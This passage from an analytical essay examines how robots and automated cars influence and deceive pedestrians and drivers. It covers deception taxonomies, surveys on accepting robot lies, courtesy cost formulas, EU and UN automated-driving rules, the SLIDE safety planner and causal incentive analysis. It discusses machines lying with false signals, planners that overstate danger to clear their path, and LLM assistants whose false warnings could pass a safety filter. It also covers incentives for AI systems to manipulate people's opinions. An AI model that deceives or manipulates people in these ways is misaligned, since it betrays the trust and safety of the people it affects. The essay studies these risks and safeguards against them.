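
*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* illustrates them with a robot that tells an elderly woman her dead husband is alive, one that expresses pain, and a housekeeping robot that secretly records people. Cases from the road fit less neatly:

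| What the car does | What the pedestrian wrongly believes | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Displays a warning about a lorry when the road is clear | Another vehicle is coming | External |
| Shows a "stopping" light but plans to drive on | The car is going to stop | Superficial |
| Holds its speed to look as if it will not yield, but would brake | The car has decided not to stop | Superficial and hidden |
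| Brakes gently to seem as if it needs a long distance | The car can't stop quickly | Hidden |

When a car falsely signals that it won't stop, the deception belongs to two of the three kinds, because it suggests that the car will keep going and hides that it is ready to brake. A false display can belong to any of the three, depending on its message.

Danaher considers hidden state deception the most troubling and thinks that superficial state deception is usually not deception at all. He argues that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's inner states, so if a companion robot consistently acts as though it cares about someone, that person is justified in treating the care as genuine. On this view, a signal is deceptive only if it conflicts with the rest of the robot's behaviour. The car that pretends it will not stop is deceptive by this standard, because it stops when someone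 steps out, but a pedestrian can't be expected to step in front of it to find out.

On the road, it matters more which mistake the pedestrian makes. A pedestrian who wrongly believes that a car will stop may be killed, while one who wrongly believes that it won't is usually delayed by a few seconds. The false "stopping" light is therefore much worse than the concealed brakes, although it is only superficial state deception. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) makes the related point that superficial state deception can lead people to overestimate a robot and trust it too much.

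Danaher's ranking makes more sense for companion robots, the main concern of *Robot Betrayal*. Hidden state deception by these robots is especially bad because it betrays a close relationship in which people expect loyalty. Danaher suggests that some machines, such as automated vehicles, may never have such relationships and would then owe people less. But a pedestrian in a moving car's trust zone depends on the car to prevent a collision, which seems a good enough reason to expect honesty from it even without a close relationship.

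Danaher also recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. The robot that passes off noodles as urgent medicine speeds up delivery for its operator and gains nothing itself.

### When people accept deception by a robot

Ronald Arkin and Borenstein, who studied robot nudges, have also worked together on surveys about deception. For *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Cruz, Chen and colleagues surveyed American adults online in early 2023. They used answers from 86 people about a human deceiver, 82 about a robot, and 78 about a robot shown mostly on video.

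The lies were meant to help the person deceived. An instructor falsely encourages an older adult who is learning to sort pills. A swimming teacher promises to catch a child who jumps into the deep end, but does not intend to. In a board game, one player secretly lets an older adult or a child win. The share of answers that accepted the deception was:

| Scenario | Human deceiver | Robot, text only | Robot, video survey |
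|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pills, older adult | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Jumping into the pool, child | 29% | 18% | 33% |
| Board game, older adult | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Board game, child | 71% | 51% | 51% |

(The pool scenario had no video, because the team did not want to put a child at risk.)

Most people rejected deception when someone could get hurt, even though the lie was meant to help that person. Their main objection to lying about the pills was that a mistake could be fatal. Many also worried that lying about the pool would make the child stop trusting robots or teachers. Cruz and colleagues conclude that people judge robots and humans similarly, but the share who accepted letting a child win was 20 percentage points lower when the opponent was a robot.

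The surveys are a rough guide. The scenarios differ in more than risk, since one is a game and another involves a broken promise. Each person also answered several versions of a scenario. The 86 people in the first survey gave 613 answers about pills, and the main statistical tests treat these as independent, which exaggerates how certain the results are. None of the scenarios involves traffic or a stranger's robot.

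People may enjoy a trick and still trust the robot less for it. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) tested playful handovers modelled on street vendors who keep snatching the cone away. People found these handovers more pleasurable and engaging than a straightforward one, but rated the robot as less reliable, less transparent and less safe. The type of handover accounted for about half of the variation in ratings of reliability and safety. A robot that plays tricks in traffic will probably also make people uneasy, even when they recognise the tricks as playful.

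### A lie that gets someone out of danger

Deception is easiest to defend when it saves the person deceived and no true warning would work in time. Suppose a man wearing headphones has stopped on a tram track and is looking at a delivery robot on the pavement. A tram is 20 metres away, coming from the side at 10 metres per second, and his hood blocks his view of it. He can't hear the robot, and he won't work out what a flashing arrow means in the two seconds before the tram reaches him. If the robot lurches towards him as though about to hit him, he will jump back off the track. The lurch is a false sign, because the software would stop the robot at the kerb.

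The lie does the man no harm beyond briefly startling him, and the robot's operator gains nothing from it. Danaher notes that most people regard those who lied to the Nazis to protect Jews in hiding as heroes, and describes Isaac and Bridewell's view that a robot may deceive people for a greater good. The tram case is easier to justify in one respect, because the lie benefits the person deceived. An absolute ban on deception would require the robot to let the tram hit the man, which is very hard to accept.

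Such cases are rare because an honest alarm, such as a horn or a shout of "Move!", is usually just as fast. The software must also be right about the tram, what the man has noticed and where he will jump. Suppose a fleet has ten million encounters a year, of which ten are real emergencies of this kind, and its software wrongly detects an emergency in one of every 10,000 encounters. Each year it would frighten about 1,000 people for no reason, or 100 for each person it might save, and some of them could jump in front of something else.

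False alarms on that scale would also weaken later signals. According to Cruz and colleagues, most studies find that people who realise a robot has deceived them trust it less and are less willing to deal with it again. In one study, trust fell when a robot merely said it was able to lie. A company that announces its policy may therefore lose some trust before its robots have deceived anyone. Keeping the policy secret, however, misleads everyone about how reliable the signals are, and people outside the company may be hurt if they hesitate at a true warning.

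This objection is strong against frequent lies but weaker against a lie told once in a million encounters. In a study by Holländer and colleagues, participants soon trusted a car's display again after an error, though they may have seen the error as a malfunction rather than a lie.

The exception is also open to abuse, because the operator decides what counts as an emergency. A company could decide that a robot stuck in a crowd is a hazard and let it lie to get out. The software might also apply the exception too broadly without anyone intending it. If a robot may lie only in danger, but lying also clears its path, a planner rewarded for progress has an incentive to overestimate danger, much as the plate-carrying robot had an incentive to seem weak.

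The exception is therefore defensible only where the machine gains nothing from the lie. The robot by the tram track passes this test because it stays on the pavement. A car fails the test if it falsely signals brake failure to make a pedestrian jump out of its way. The car is itself the danger and should stop if it can.

Another way to judge the lie is to ask whether the person would agree to it afterwards. The man on the track probably would, but a pedestrian who had hurried aside for a bowl of noodles probably would not. The operator would have to tell the man what happened, because if he still thinks the robot malfunctioned, his relief about the tram isn't agreement to being deceived. The operator would also have to ask the people the robot frightened by mistake.

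Agreement in advance is a fairer test, because it includes everyone who might be deceived. The surveys offer only indirect evidence of whether people would agree. Between 67 and 82 per cent of answers opposed the false promise to catch the child, but the teacher in that story created the danger and could have taught the child honestly. People might well accept a lie that was the only way to prevent an injury. They would also need to know how often the robot is right about the tram, since they might accept one that is nearly always right but reject one that causes a hundred false scares for each rescue.

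## Measuring what giving way costs the person

Engineers can make the planner's score include what a person loses by giving way, so that the machine is more likely to move itself when moving the person would cause a greater loss. They first have to decide what counts as a loss, because a person can only be worse off compared with some other situation.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, worked out a way to do this for a car and a human driver. They were responding to planners like the one that Sadigh and colleagues built in 2016, whose score left out what the driver lost by braking. (Dragan worked on both.)

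The courteous car minimises this cost:

C = C_self + λ · max{0, C_H − C_alt}

C_self covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and progress. C_H is the driver's cost if the car follows its plan and the driver responds as well as possible. C_alt is the lowest cost the driver could have had in an alternative situation, and λ sets how much the driver's loss counts. Sun and colleagues considered three alternatives:

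- The car is not on the road.
- The car does whatever is best for the driver.
- The car carries on as it was, for example at a constant speed.

Suppose two lanes merge into one, and the car and the driver arrive side by side. If the car cuts in, it loses no time and the driver loses 4 seconds. If it drops back, it loses 2 seconds and the driver loses none. If it just held its speed, the driver would have to slow down and slot in behind, losing 3 seconds. With λ at 1 and costs in seconds, the car chooses as follows:

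| Alternative | Driver's loss in the alternative | Courtesy cost of cutting in | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car absent | 0 | 4 | Drops back |
| Car wholly helpful | 0 | 4 | Drops back |
| Car carries on as before | 3 | 1 | Cuts in |

Dropping back has no courtesy cost in any row, so its total cost is always 2. The car cuts in only when the courtesy cost of doing so is below 2. If λ were above 2, the car would drop back in the last row too.

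The zero in the formula matters as much as the alternative, because without it the car in the last row would get credit for saving the driver 3 seconds by dropping back. Dropping back would then have a total cost of 2 − 3 = −1, compared with 1 for cutting in, so the car would drop back.

Sun and colleagues included the zero because people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so the car should concentrate on not making drivers worse off. They also thought that a car penalised for the driver's whole cost, including delays it had not caused, might be too cautious. But the formula avoids this only if the comparison is with the car carrying on. If the comparison is with a wholly helpful car, the zero never applies, because no plan can leave the driver better off than that car would. C_alt is then a fixed number subtracted from the cost of every plan, so it doesn't affect which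 plan has the lowest cost, and the car drives exactly as if it were penalised for the driver's whole cost. The same is true of the comparison with an absent car, unless the car can actively help the driver, such as by holding back another vehicle.

### Which comparison is fair

Choosing the alternative raises the same problem as choosing the baseline for coercion. None of the three alternatives matches the moral baseline, which is what the person is entitled to. Carrying on as before is closer to the statistical baseline. Suppose a pedestrian with priority is waiting at a crossing while a car approaches at a steady speed. If the car carries on as before, the pedestrian has to wait. Driving through therefore leaves the pedestrian no worse off than this alternative, so its courtesy cost is zero, even though the car has taken the pedestrian's turn.

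The other two alternatives can be too generous to the person giving way. A driver waiting in a side road would not have to wait if an approaching car on the main road vanished, so the formula penalises that car for the driver's whole wait, even if the car has priority.

Designers could instead compare the driver's outcome with the best one the driver could get if everybody respected priority. In the merging example, if the driver has priority, that best outcome is to lose nothing, so cutting in has a courtesy cost of 4 and the car drops back. If the car has priority, the driver's best outcome is to slot in behind it, so cutting in has a courtesy cost of 1 and the car goes ahead. This method works only where a rule settles who has priority.

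Comparing a plan with the car's previous behaviour also lets the car increase pressure gradually with little penalty. The planner in Sun and colleagues' simulations recalculates every tenth of a second, each time comparing its plan with what the car was doing a moment earlier. Suppose a car squeezes a driver in four stages, each of which delays the driver by one second more than if the car had carried on as it was. At every stage, the penalty is 2 for dropping back and 1 for squeezing further, so the car never drops back and the driver loses 4 seconds. Designers can prevent this by comparing every plan with the car's behaviour at the start of the encounter, before it has put any pressure on the driver.

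### Simulated courtesy and real lane changes

Sun and colleagues tested the courtesy term on a simulated road at one-tenth scale. A car without the term merged just in front of a driver, who had to brake. As the team raised λ, the car left a larger gap, until the driver no longer had to slow down. When the driver was going slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind instead. At an intersection, the courteous car waited for an oncoming driver to pass before turning left, while the car without the term turned at once and made the driver brake.

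The three alternatives gave the same results in these scenes because the driver would have gone straight on at the same speed in each. They gave different results when a driver was turning right into the path of an autonomous car coming from the left. The autonomous car went first when the alternative was that it carried on as before, but slowed down to let the driver turn when the alternative was an absent or wholly helpful car. The formula counts the car as courteous in every case, so calling a car courteous means little unless the company also explains which alternative it used.

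In one scenario, something was blocking the car's lane and it had to borrow the oncoming one. With a high enough λ, it first backed up to stop the car behind it from pulling out, so that an oncoming driver could pass undisturbed. Sun and colleagues call this "truly collaborative behavior", though they doubt it would be practical on a real road. They had made the car courteous only to the oncoming driver, so the delay to the car behind did not count. A courtesy term that covers only one person can therefore encourage a car to crowd others on that person's behalf.

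The team also tested whether the courtesy term helps explain how people drive. They took 153 lane changes from video of Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, and used 100 to estimate what drivers care about, once with the term and once without. For the other 53, the version with the term predicted paths that were closer to the real ones and left larger gaps for the driver behind.

This is some evidence that drivers consider the people they merge in front of, but drivers may instead leave a gap to avoid being hit from behind. Adding the term also changed the other estimates. Relative to the weight on reaching the new lane, the weight on smooth acceleration rose more than a hundredfold and the weight on keeping to the speed limit fell by about the same factor. Some of the improvement may come from modeling smoother driving.

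The estimated λ describes how courteous human drivers are. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers may want a car to be more courteous than that, particularly when it has no passengers to delay.

### A factor between selfish and selfless

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, did without an alternative situation and gave each side's goals a share of a single score:

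R_J = s · R_R + (1 − s) · R_H

R_R is the car's reward, R_H is the driver's, and s is a selfishness factor. When s is 1, the planner counts only the car's reward; when s is 0, only the driver's; and when s is 0.5, both equally. The planner chooses the plan for the car and the plan for the driver that together maximize R_J. The car then carries out the first step of its own plan, and the driver's plan serves as a prediction.

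Twenty-one people took part in the experiment, and the team kept the results of the 19 who had a driving licence. Each used a keyboard to drive a simulated car that had to swap lanes with an automated one within 100 or 200 metres. They did not know that software was driving the other car. The team varied s between runs and recorded how often each side failed to reach its lane before the road ended:

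| Selfishness factor | Driver failed | Automated car failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

Both sides did best when s was 0.6. Drivers also merged significantly sooner at 0.6 than when the car was fully selfish (p < 0.05). The differences in failure rates are less certain because the team recorded only 325 runs, about 54 for each value of s, so the gap between 8.3 and 4.3 per cent amounts to only a few runs.

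Surprisingly, the car reached its own lane more often when its score included the driver's goal, which Bansal and colleagues explain by the car's predictions. The planner chooses the car's plan and the driver's predicted plan to maximise the same score, so a fully selfish car also predicts that the driver will work towards the car's goal. Real drivers didn't, so the car probably had to keep changing its plan. Because s controls both how much the car values the driver's goal and how it expects the driver to behave, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from consideration and how much from better predictions.

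The wholly selfless car failed because it had no preference between lanes. It wandered between them even after the driver had merged and left it free to go. Participants rated it the least considerate of the six, although its score counted only their interests. Among the other five, they rated the less selfish cars as more considerate. A machine that gives way without apparent purpose is hard to cooperate with, which is a reason not to simply maximize the weight on the person's interests.

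Swapping lanes is also an unusually favourable test, because each side needs the space the other is leaving. At a crossing or in a narrow passage, one side has to wait, so a fair weighting can't make both faster.

### Who takes responsibility for avoidance

Cosner and colleagues, who split a safety constraint into one share for each party, offer a way to measure who does the avoiding. In the passage, their split could look like this:

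v_R ≥ −α(h)/2 + γ

v_H ≥ −α(h)/2 − γ

As before, v_R and v_H are the speeds at which the robot and the pedestrian back away, and α(h) is zero when the gap is exactly one metre. Adding the two lines gives the original joint constraint. Changing γ shifts responsibility between the robot and the pedestrian. If γ is 0.5 metres per second and the gap is one metre, the robot has to retreat at half a metre per second or faster, while the pedestrian may advance at up to that speed. If γ is −0.5, the pedestrian has to retreat instead.

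In Seoul, γ would presumably be negative, since pedestrians did most of the yielding. Designers need that value to predict what people will do, but they don't have to use it to set the robot's own share of responsibility. They can safely give the robot a larger γ than custom does, because the two shares then add up to more than the constraint requires, which leaves a safety margin. If they give it a smaller γ, the shares add up to less than the constraint requires, and the robot and pedestrian may get too close.

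### What averages hide

A single figure for γ, or for the cost of giving way, can hide large differences between people. Suppose a robot meets 100 pedestrians a day in a passage. Ninety can step aside in one second, and ten, who use crutches or a wheelchair, need eight. The average is 1.7 seconds. If the robot loses 2 seconds by waiting, a planner that uses the average with λ at 1 will never wait. Together the pedestrians lose 170 seconds a day, and the ten slowest lose almost half of that.

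A planner that estimated each person's own cost would wait for those ten and go ahead of the other 90. Pedestrians would lose 90 seconds in total and the robot 20, so even the combined delay would fall. An average also doesn't show how often the same person is delayed. Someone who lives beside the passage, needs eight seconds to get out of the way and meets the robot six times a day would lose almost five hours a year.

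Even with individual estimates, a planner that minimises total cost will make the people who give way most easily yield most often. If one neighbour always steps aside early and another always stands still, the planner will estimate a lower cost for the first each time. Each decision may look reasonable on its own, but the first neighbour will do all the yielding. To correct this, a robot would need to record who yielded last time, which means recognising people in the street. An operator can avoid that by keeping tallies by place and type of road user instead, such as how often its robots wait for wheelchair users at each crossing.

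*Doing Right by Not Doing Wrong in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2022 paper by Londoño, Röfer and colleagues, makes a similar point about robots that learn from watching people. In their example, a robot watches pairs of people tidy a table and learns that each partner should move about the same number of items. This is unfair to a partner with a disability who can't move as many in the same time. They also warn that a small group of people may carry so little statistical weight that the robot learns behavior that makes them uncomfortable. Hiding personal characteristics from the software doesn't prevent this, because treating everyone the same can still burden some people more.

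One proposal is for robots to learn what people find unfair and avoid it, since people agree more readily about what is unfair than about what is perfectly fair. The robot would adjust as soon as people around it objected. This might work for two colleagues at a table, but a pedestrian who has just backed into a doorway is unlikely to stay and give the robot feedback.

European law already distinguishes between considering someone's vulnerability and ranking people's lives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which sets technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles, forbids any weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also provides that a car's strategy for avoiding collisions should consider how vulnerable road users are. Leaving more time for someone who walks slowly takes account of their vulnerability,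 which the ban on weighting doesn't prevent.

### Right of way

Traffic law mostly settles priority by requiring one road user to give way to another, but this does not mean the other may always go. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules developed at Intel's subsidiary Mobileye, includes the principle that right of way is given, not taken. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (Elli and Weast, 2021) explains that a car with priority may still be wise to yield to one that fails to stop. Elli and Weast both worked for Intel, so they had an interest in regulators adopting these ideas.

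For the car that has to give way, Elli and Weast turn the principle into a distance. The car must always be able to stop before it enters the path of the traffic with priority:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b)

Here v is the car's speed, ρ is its response time, a is the fastest it might accelerate before responding, and b is the rate at which it can be sure of braking. With v = 10 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s², the car needs about 20.4 metres to stop.

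This protects people if the car has misjudged them, but it doesn't stop the car from pressuring them to give way by braking late. The car in the example can approach at full speed until it is 20.4 metres away, so a driver or cyclist with priority may give up their turn even though the car has kept to the distance rule. The courtesy term would count that loss, unless it compared the outcome with one where the car continued at full speed.

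### How much braking a car may force on others

Some rules also limit the effect on the other driver. A European draft from 2021 would have required a car turning across traffic that had priority to leave at least four seconds before the other vehicle reached the point where their paths met. It set the same minimum for a vehicle coming up behind after a lane change. Elli and Weast objected that a fixed time suits some speeds and not others. The four-second rule would require a car doing 20 kilometres per hour to have a gap of 33 metres to move in front of a driver doing 50, but it would require no gap at all if both were doing 50.

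The Commission's 2022 regulation instead uses limits that vary with speed. When an automated car turns or crosses, traffic with priority "should not have to decelerate". The regulation then sets a minimum time gap by assuming that the other driver reacts within 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but less than half of what a car can do on a dry road. Under these assumptions, a driver doing 50 kilometres per hour needs about 53 metres to stop before the crossing point, and one doing 30 needs about 24 metres. The flat four-second rule would have required 56 and 33 metres.

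The regulation therefore contains both an ideal, that nobody with priority has to slow down, and a looser limit for when someone does. For a car that turns across oncoming traffic, it allows the looser limit only "if justified by the traffic density". This is a sensible answer to the freezing robot problem, because a car can wait for a gap that makes nobody brake when the road is quiet but might wait a very long time when it is busy. The figures apply where there are no more specific traffic rules, and a manufacturer may depart from them if it documents its reasons and shows that the car is still safe. The figures come from the 2022 text, which the European Commission amended in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

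For lane changes, the European rules refer to *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers automated lane keeping and, since January 2023, automated lane changes. A later amendment, described on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (*UN R157*, 2025), limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the car can "assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle". A car can't limit how hard the driver behind has to brake unless it can detect how fast that driver is approaching.

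The UN's newest rules are broader and less exact. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. There are two, UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation, because countries belong to two different treaties on vehicle standards. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), both rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring cars in service and on a safety case, which is a manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk.

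*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft global technical regulation, describes the draft's performance requirements as general and qualitative. For example, the car's driving must not cause a collision. The draft set no numerical performance limits, so it had no equivalent of the European figure of 3 metres per second squared. Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its own regulations.

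The draft UN regulation addresses unreasonable disruption to traffic, and British officials proposed guidance on what that means in April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the requirement would permit normal interactions in which other road users have to adapt their speed, such as when a car joins from a slip road or slows for a traffic light. This is reasonable, because a car that never made anyone adjust could hardly drive in traffic. But what counts as "normal" depends on what is common, so if automated cars make abrupt merging common, more of it will be permitted.

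The UN sent Regulation No. 185 to the countries in the treaty on 30 July 2026. According to the notice from the United Nations (2026), it will take effect on the date set in its text for every country that has not objected or opted out.

Regulators also need records to enforce a limit on forced braking. The 2022 European regulation requires cars to log collisions and emergency manoeuvres, but they must keep a record of a completed lane change only if it happened within 30 seconds before such an event or an abandoned lane change. If a car merges and the driver behind brakes hard but safely, the car need not keep any record of it. Manufacturers could fill this gap by logging how sharply other vehicles slow after each manoeuvre, which the car's sensors can often measure.

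These European rules apply to cars, vans, buses and lorries, so they don't cover a knee-high delivery robot on a pavement. Nobody has set a limit on how much such a robot may slow a pedestrian down, and designers who add a courtesy term have to choose their own baseline for measuring the delay. The fairest baseline seems to be a pavement with no robot on it, because people could use the pavement freely before the robots came. A pedestrian's whole delay would then count, including the part that pedestrians have come to accept as usual.

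## Safeguards in the planner: a way out, and no incentive to influence

A courtesy term makes a machine count the delays it causes, but the machine will still push people to give way when it gains enough by doing so, and someone may get hurt if they don't. Engineers have proposed two further safeguards. One lets a machine influence a person only while it can still avoid harm if the person doesn't react as intended. The other removes the machine's reason to influence people.

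### Keeping a way out

Pandya and colleagues designed a planner called SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments) for a robot arm that shares a table with a person. The table holds two mugs and two bottles, and neither the robot nor the person knows which object the other wants.

SLIDE starts from a reach-avoid game, in which a robot tries to reach a target without ever entering a failure state, while an imaginary opponent does everything physically possible to stop it. Two functions describe the situation x. The function l(x) is zero or less when the robot has reached an object, and g(x) is greater than zero when the two arms have collided. The value of a situation is:

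V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over u_R of max over u_H of V(x⁺) } }

Here u_R is the robot's next action, u_H is the person's, and x⁺ is the resulting situation. In the innermost part, the robot chooses the action with the best worst case, assuming the person does whatever is worst for the robot. The minimum with l(x) means it is enough to be at a target now. The maximum with g(x) means nothing later can make up for a collision now. If V(x) is zero or less, the robot can reach a target without a collision whatever the person does.

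A robot that follows this rule is very cautious, because hardly anyone tries to collide with a robot arm. SLIDE therefore considers only the reactions that a conditional prediction makes plausible. A neural network receives the last second of both arms' movements, the positions and types of the objects, and the robot's planned path for the next two seconds. It predicts several ways the person might move in the next second and gives each a probability. The software discards the improbable ones and works out the range of actions that covers the rest. The opponent in the game may choose any action in that range, U_H(u_R), but none outside it:

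V(x_e) = max{ g(x_e), min{ l(x_e), min over u_R of max over u_H in U_H(u_R) of V(x_e⁺) } }

The situation x_e now includes the robot's current forecast as well as the arms' positions, so the robot can plan for becoming more or less sure about the person.

Suppose a robot arm needs 0.2 seconds to get clear of a mug, and a person's hand can move at up to 2 metres per second. If the robot plans for the worst case, the arm must give up the mug once the hand is within 40 centimetres. If it instead predicts that someone who sees the arm reaching will move at no more than 1 metre per second, the arm can keep going until the hand is 20 centimetres away. This gives the person longer to notice the arm and choose something else. But if the hand moves at 2 metres per second after all, it arrives in 0.1 seconds, before the arm can get clear.

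The robot's way out is a safety backup, an action it can still take to avoid harm if the person does not react as intended. SLIDE guarantees a backup only against the reactions its forecast includes as plausible, so the safeguard may fail if the person reacts in some other way.

On average, the conditional forecast reduced the range of actions from the physical maximum of 20 units to about 8, while a forecast that ignored the robot's plan reduced it to about 12.5. When the simulated person was changing targets, the range widened to about 13 with the conditional forecast and about 14 with the other forecast. This is reassuring for safety, because the robot became more cautious when people were hardest to predict.

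### A thousand simulated trials

Pandya and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times from random starting positions, with a limit of 15 seconds:

| Method | Collided | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Override based on a hand-tuned danger score | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Game against a worst-case person | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Game with an unconditional forecast | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
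| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was about a quarter faster than the worst-case method. It had 19 collisions, compared with 14 for the worst-case method, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The worst-case robot ran out of time in 1.6 per cent of trials because it kept waiting for the person to move away, while SLIDE almost never ran out of time. The danger score was a weak comparison because the team had tuned it by hand and it sometimes required movements that the arm could not make.

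In theory, a robot that starts with V at zero or less should never collide with a person who stays within the range. But each situation is described by 39 numbers, which is too many to solve the game exactly, so the software learned an approximation by playing against a simulated opponent for 61 hours. Pandya and colleagues say that stronger assurances would require further checks of the learned values. A collision rate of 1.9 per cent would be far too high for a real robot arm, which might reach for something hundreds of times a day.

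The team also tested people whom the forecasting network had not seen in training. With a stubborn person, who never changed target, SLIDE first tried to influence them, then backed off and took another object. Its collision rate was 1.8 per cent. With an adversarial person, who always went for whatever the robot seemed to want, the rate rose to 3.8 per cent. Real people sometimes behave like this. In Soni and Fox's experiment, some participants deliberately tested the car's emergency stop. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the worst-case method when the forecasts start to fail.

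All of these people were simulated, and nobody appears to have published a trial of SLIDE with real people. Related planners have had small trials. In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025), 24 people took turns building a tower while a drone circled the workspace. The new planner had fewer collisions than an existing one and completed more circuits. But the drone's task was to stay out of people's way, so the trial provides little evidence about whether it is safe to rely on people to move.

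*AToM* (2025) comes closer, because its robot and a person had to settle who would go through a doorway first. Ten people did this 20 times each without a collision, but 200 safe rounds are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 1.5 per cent. People also changed their habits during the trial. One participant always went first after the fifth round, while another went first for several rounds and then began to give way after the fifteenth. A forecast trained on first encounters could miss such changes.

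### Why a way out is not enough

Even a perfect backup would protect people only from danger, because the value equation includes the robot's target and the collisions it must avoid, but not what the person wanted. Designers could add failure states, such as one in which someone with priority has to retreat, but they would first have to decide who has priority.

The same limit applies when a machine influences people with words. The doctoral thesis *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya, 2025) extends the method to assistants based on large language models. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) tested this in simulation in *From Refusal to Recovery*, including with an assistant that advises a driver. Their software predicts whether the assistant's next output will lead to a collision and, if so, replaces it with a safer one. Most existing safeguards only block a dangerous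 output, which does not help a driver already heading for an obstacle.

The replacement advice only has to keep the car from crashing. If a false warning about a lorry makes the driver brake in time, it meets that requirement as well as a true warning about the real obstacle. A company that wants an honest assistant has to require honesty separately.

### Removing the reason to influence

A planner has an incentive to move people if its score improves when they move and it can predict that its plan will move them. An unconditional forecast, which is the same whatever the machine plans to do, removes the second condition. In the earlier example of the car cutting in, a fixed forecast that the driver will not brake reduces the cut from four metres to one, because the car gets no credit for braking that it causes.

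Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a way to check for such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a node for the machine's decision, nodes for the things the decision may affect, and a node for the machine's score. Arrows show what causes what. For the robot in the two-metre passage, the important paths are:

- robot's plan → robot's position → gap → score
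- robot's plan → pedestrian's position → gap → score

The second path exists because the minimum distance is a joint constraint. It gives the robot what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive, meaning that it can improve its score by controlling the pedestrian's position. Their formal test compares two expected scores:

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

U is the score under the machine's best plan. U_{X_d} is the score if everything stays the same except that X, here the pedestrian's position, responds as though the machine had made some other decision d. Suppose the robot's best plan is to drive forward while sounding its horn. If it did so but the pedestrian behaved as though the robot had waited quietly by the wall, the pedestrian would no longer step back, the robot would break its distance rule and the score would fall. The robot therefore has an incentive to control where the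 pedestrian stands.

Everitt and colleagues proved that such an incentive is possible only if the diagram has a path from the decision through X to the score. An engineer can therefore rule out the incentive by showing that no such path exists, without knowing any of the numbers. If there is a path, the diagram shows that an incentive may exist but not how strong it is. Either conclusion depends on the diagram being correct, and people can disagree about which arrows belong in it.

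Everitt and colleagues' main example is a service that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. It can get more clicks by showing people what they like, or by changing their opinions so that their clicks become easier to predict. The researchers suggest scoring it on the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would make with their original opinions, so that it gains nothing by changing them.

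Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extended this idea to machines that make a series of decisions. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to cause harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The machine then maximises:

U(a, Z_ā)

This is the score the machine would get from action a if the delicate part, Z, developed as it would have under a default action ā. The score counts everything the action achieves except what it achieves by changing Z.

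Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path, along a river, earns 10, but a person is standing on that path. An ordinary planner pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. A planner with the new objective calculates its score as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. A penalty for pushing people into rivers would also work here, but the method is meant for cases where designers can't write down the right penalty.

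If the person falls in for some other reason, the machine takes the short way. Similarly, a delivery robot would drive through a gap that a pedestrian had opened unprompted, which seems reasonable. But when Farquhar and colleagues made the machine choose a random action 10 per cent of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the short way. A company that profits from such accidents has less reason to prevent them, even if the planner has no incentive to cause them.

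### Choosing what would have happened anyway

The method depends on the chosen default, much as courtesy depends on the alternative designers use for comparison. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate how the delicate part would have developed. Designers can simulate a default policy they trust, apply a rule about how things usually change, or assume that nothing changes. For the robot in the passage, this could mean predicting what the pedestrian would do if the robot waited by the wall, assuming the pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed, or assuming the pedestrian stands still.

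With a badly chosen default, the robot's plan can still rely on influencing people. Suppose a company builds its rule from recordings of pedestrians meeting delivery robots. Most of those pedestrians gave way, so the rule predicts that the next one will too. The new robot gets no credit for causing this, but it still plans to drive through the space. The company can avoid this by using the robot that waits by the wall as the default, but then it has to estimate how pedestrians behave around a waiting robot, which its recordings may not show.

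### The price, and the influence that remains

Removing a planner's incentive to influence people will sometimes make the outcome worse for everyone. In the simulated table trials, the planner with the unconditional forecast was slower than SLIDE. In one trial, it chose the nearest object and waited for the person to move, while SLIDE immediately reached for an object, which led the person to move to a different part of the table.

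That comparison involved only one person. In a crowd, a planner that uses an unconditional forecast may freeze or, as in the cafeteria trials, behave less safely than a cooperative one. A strict ban on using people's reactions also rules out helpful influence, such as the way Dragan's robot hands people a mug.

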